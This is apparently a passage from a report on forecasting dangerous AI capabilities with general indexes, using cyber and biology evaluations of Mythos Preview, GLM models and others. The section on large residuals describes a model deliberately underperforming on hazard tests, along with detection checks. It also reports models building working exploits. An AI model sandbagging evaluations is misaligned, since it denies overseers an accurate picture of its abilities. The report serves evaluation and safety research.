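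*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) proposes that Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks, using reinforcement learning. The essay notes that gains were enormous in cybersecurity, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, the pattern that targeted training tends to produce. Hacking also suits this kind of training because there is plenty of open software to practise on and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had suitable environments from its safety tests. The author had no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative.

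In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives more weight to model size. He thinks the model fits the existing trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. This would fit a deep world, in which a larger model improves broadly and passes a dangerous threshold in one area first.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 built 15 working exploits on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, and Mythos Preview built 157. This rise could reflect only moderate progress, because scores can multiply quickly near the bottom of an S-shaped curve. If ExploitGym had the same slope as the ARC-AGI puzzles, a gain of about 12 points on the general index would account for the whole rise. Leading models took seven or eight months to gain that much between August 2025 and November 2026, but these two models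 came out two months apart. So either general capability also jumped or something specific to cybersecurity improved.

There is some evidence for both. The trend in Anthropic's own version of the general index steepened with Mythos Preview. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about 3 months ahead. But general progress can also put a model ahead of the time trend, so a lead is evidence of targeted training only if the model was less far ahead on the general index.

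Most of those benchmarks measure how well models exploit flaws, and Epoch AI considered the evidence on how well they find flaws much less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so part of the increase could come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Earlier tools had apparently found most of curl's flaws already.

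A jump in exploiting flaws and an uncertain one in finding them fits the targeted-training explanation, since exploits are easier to check automatically than newly found flaws. It also fits Anthropic's explanation, since an exploit may take many dependent steps and a model with better reasoning and autonomy should therefore improve most at exploitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly reported larger gains on long simulated attacks than on separate hacking challenges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

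Carlini and colleagues' statement deserves more weight than the essay's because they know how Anthropic trained the model and the essay's author does not. But "not explicitly" does not rule out closely related training, such as practice at repairing security flaws. Even if their account is right, attacking code is similar to writing it, so the case supports using coding ability to warn of cybersecurity dangers, but not of dangers less related to coding.

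### Open and closed models

If cybersecurity capability follows general capability, open models should trail the best closed models by the same amount of time in both. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 open models have been an average of four months behind on its general index. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

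Much of what looks like a weakness specific to cybersecurity may come from the date used to measure the lag. If we use GLM-5.3's release in August instead of October, the model was only four or five months behind, which is close to the general gap.

The two government institutes tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found no special weakness in cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months, depending on the test. The methods differ, but the results are consistent with a cyber gap about equal to the general one.

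GLM-5.3 is also relevant to the dispute about Mythos Preview. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* predicted that open developers could reach similar hacking skill within a year by training existing models further, without needing a model as large as Mythos. Four months later, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By October, GLM-5.3 was within 5 points of Mythos Preview on the cyber index. Post-training can therefore bring a model close to Mythos Preview's cyber score. But Z.ai called the cyber skills "emergent" and presented GLM-5.3 mainly as a coding model, so the result does not show that Z.ai trained the model directly on attacks.

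Similar general scores can still hide large differences in danger. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview are a clear example.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| High-school competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

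An index based only on the science and mathematics tests would rate the models about equal, because they score near the maximum on both. PortBench is unrelated to security, but it separates the models about as well as ExploitBench does. So part of the apparent hacking-specific difference may be a difference in general capability that easier tests no longer detect.

Even within cybersecurity, a single benchmark score can be misleading. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench but scored 66% to GPT-5.5's 71% on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges. The difference on CTF-Archive could be due to chance, but if Mythos Preview also had a 16-point lead there, it would almost certainly have shown up in the results.

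### Biology

Evidence on biology is thinner because most of it is judgements about thresholds, not comparable scores. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace rare expert talent. *Overview*, an online guide to the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 because it was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Anthropic later placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 but below CB-2.

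The model that Anthropic considered too dangerous in cybersecurity for general release had not crossed the higher threshold in biology. The model could be dangerous in one domain and not the other, as can happen in a contingent world. The same result could also occur in a deep world, if replacing a rare biologist requires more general capability than writing a browser exploit. Telling these explanations apart would require biology scores for many models, to check whether the models that are unusually good at hacking for their index are average at biology.

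The high correlation Ren and colleagues found for biology is consistent with Anthropic's judgement, because a model can know a great deal of hazardous biology and still be unable to choose between hypotheses or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. A forecast based on a knowledge test could therefore predict the danger years too early, or miss it if models gain the practical skills in some other way.

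### What a large residual may mean

The residual is the difference between a model's score on a hazard test and the score that its general index predicts. Some large residuals are due to chance. Six developers and three hazards give 18 residuals, and if they are independent, the probability that at least one falls outside its 95% range is about 60%. A large residual that persists on a second test or in the next model needs an explanation.

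A score far above the prediction suggests targeted training, on the hazard itself or on something close to it. The tester can ask the developer what it trained the model on and check whether related skills rose too. The cause may also be a broad skill that the index covers poorly, such as working for many hours without supervision. In that case, the model should do unusually well on long tasks unrelated to the hazard.

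A score far below the prediction is not necessarily reassuring, because the model may lack one skill that the task needs, and the next version may have it. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to carry on with a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting because ordinary training for office work could improve a model's ability to carry on with a long plan.

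Poor elicitation can also produce a low score, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. If better software or more computation raises the score a lot, the model already had much of the ability. Safeguards can also lower a score. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards. Anyone who tested only Fable 5 could mistake a refusal for an inability. CAISI therefore measured the capabilities of American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

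The most worrying possibility is that the model can do the task but deliberately does it badly. A tester might notice that it fails easy steps while succeeding at harder ones that depend on the same knowledge. Testers can also train a copy of the model on a few examples. If its score rises sharply, the model probably already had the ability, since a few examples are unlikely to teach a complex skill. A model that had merely misunderstood the format would also improve, so this check can reveal hidden ability but not whether the model failed on purpose.

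A general index helps with all these checks because testers can use it to identify surprising scores. But they cannot use it to detect a model that underperforms on everything, since the index and the hazard scores would fall together.

### How indexes enter safety decisions

Anthropic has used a general index to look for acceleration in AI development. One threshold in its safety policy concerns models that could automate AI research, and a sudden rise in capability might be a sign of this. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another page of the same guide, describes an internal index covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Anthropic splits the index's history at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

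For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic made the split. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for earlier models, and attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. The index alone could not have supported that attribution, because it rises in the same way whether people or AI systems made the discoveries.

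A single model can also change the ratio substantially. Suppose the index had been rising by one point a month, and the later part contains five models released a month apart. If the first four are exactly on trend and the fifth is five points above it, a line fitted to all five has a slope of two points a month, so one strong model doubles the ratio. Mythos Preview's position on the index was also less certain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it.

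CAISI publishes an overall index and a separate one for cybersecurity, both built with item response theory. This is a sensible compromise, since the overall index describes general progress and the separate one lets CAISI measure hacking ability without assuming that it follows that progress. AISI goes further in its report on open models and warns that its cyber results do not support inferences about other capabilities. Anthropic has relied on biology evaluations, not the general index, for decisions about biology.

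The main argument for testing each danger directly is that forecast errors can be large and harmful. A seven-month surprise like the one in cybersecurity is well within the worked example's margin of ±16 months, but defenders would still lose seven months of preparation. Direct tests also describe the danger in practical terms. A score of 160 on the cyber index means little to most people, but they can understand the danger when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

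Direct tests have weaknesses too. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes the co-founder of a security company whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

Grading the steps towards a dangerous ability can give a warning before any model completes the whole task. ExploitBench checks 16 capabilities, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker wants. All the models could trigger flaws, and Opus 4.6 could gain some control inside the browser's protected area, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of it. If the benchmark had existed in February, it would have shown that Opus 4.6 could complete some of the steps, even though its rate of finished exploits was then close to zero.

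A developer can also use the index to decide when to begin the expensive direct tests. In the worked example, starting when the predicted crossing is 16 months away gives about a 97.5% chance that a single developer's model has not already crossed the threshold. This rule assumes that the past relationship between the index and the dangerous capability still holds. Adding training close to a hazard may break that relationship, so a developer should repeat the direct tests after such a change even if the index has not moved.
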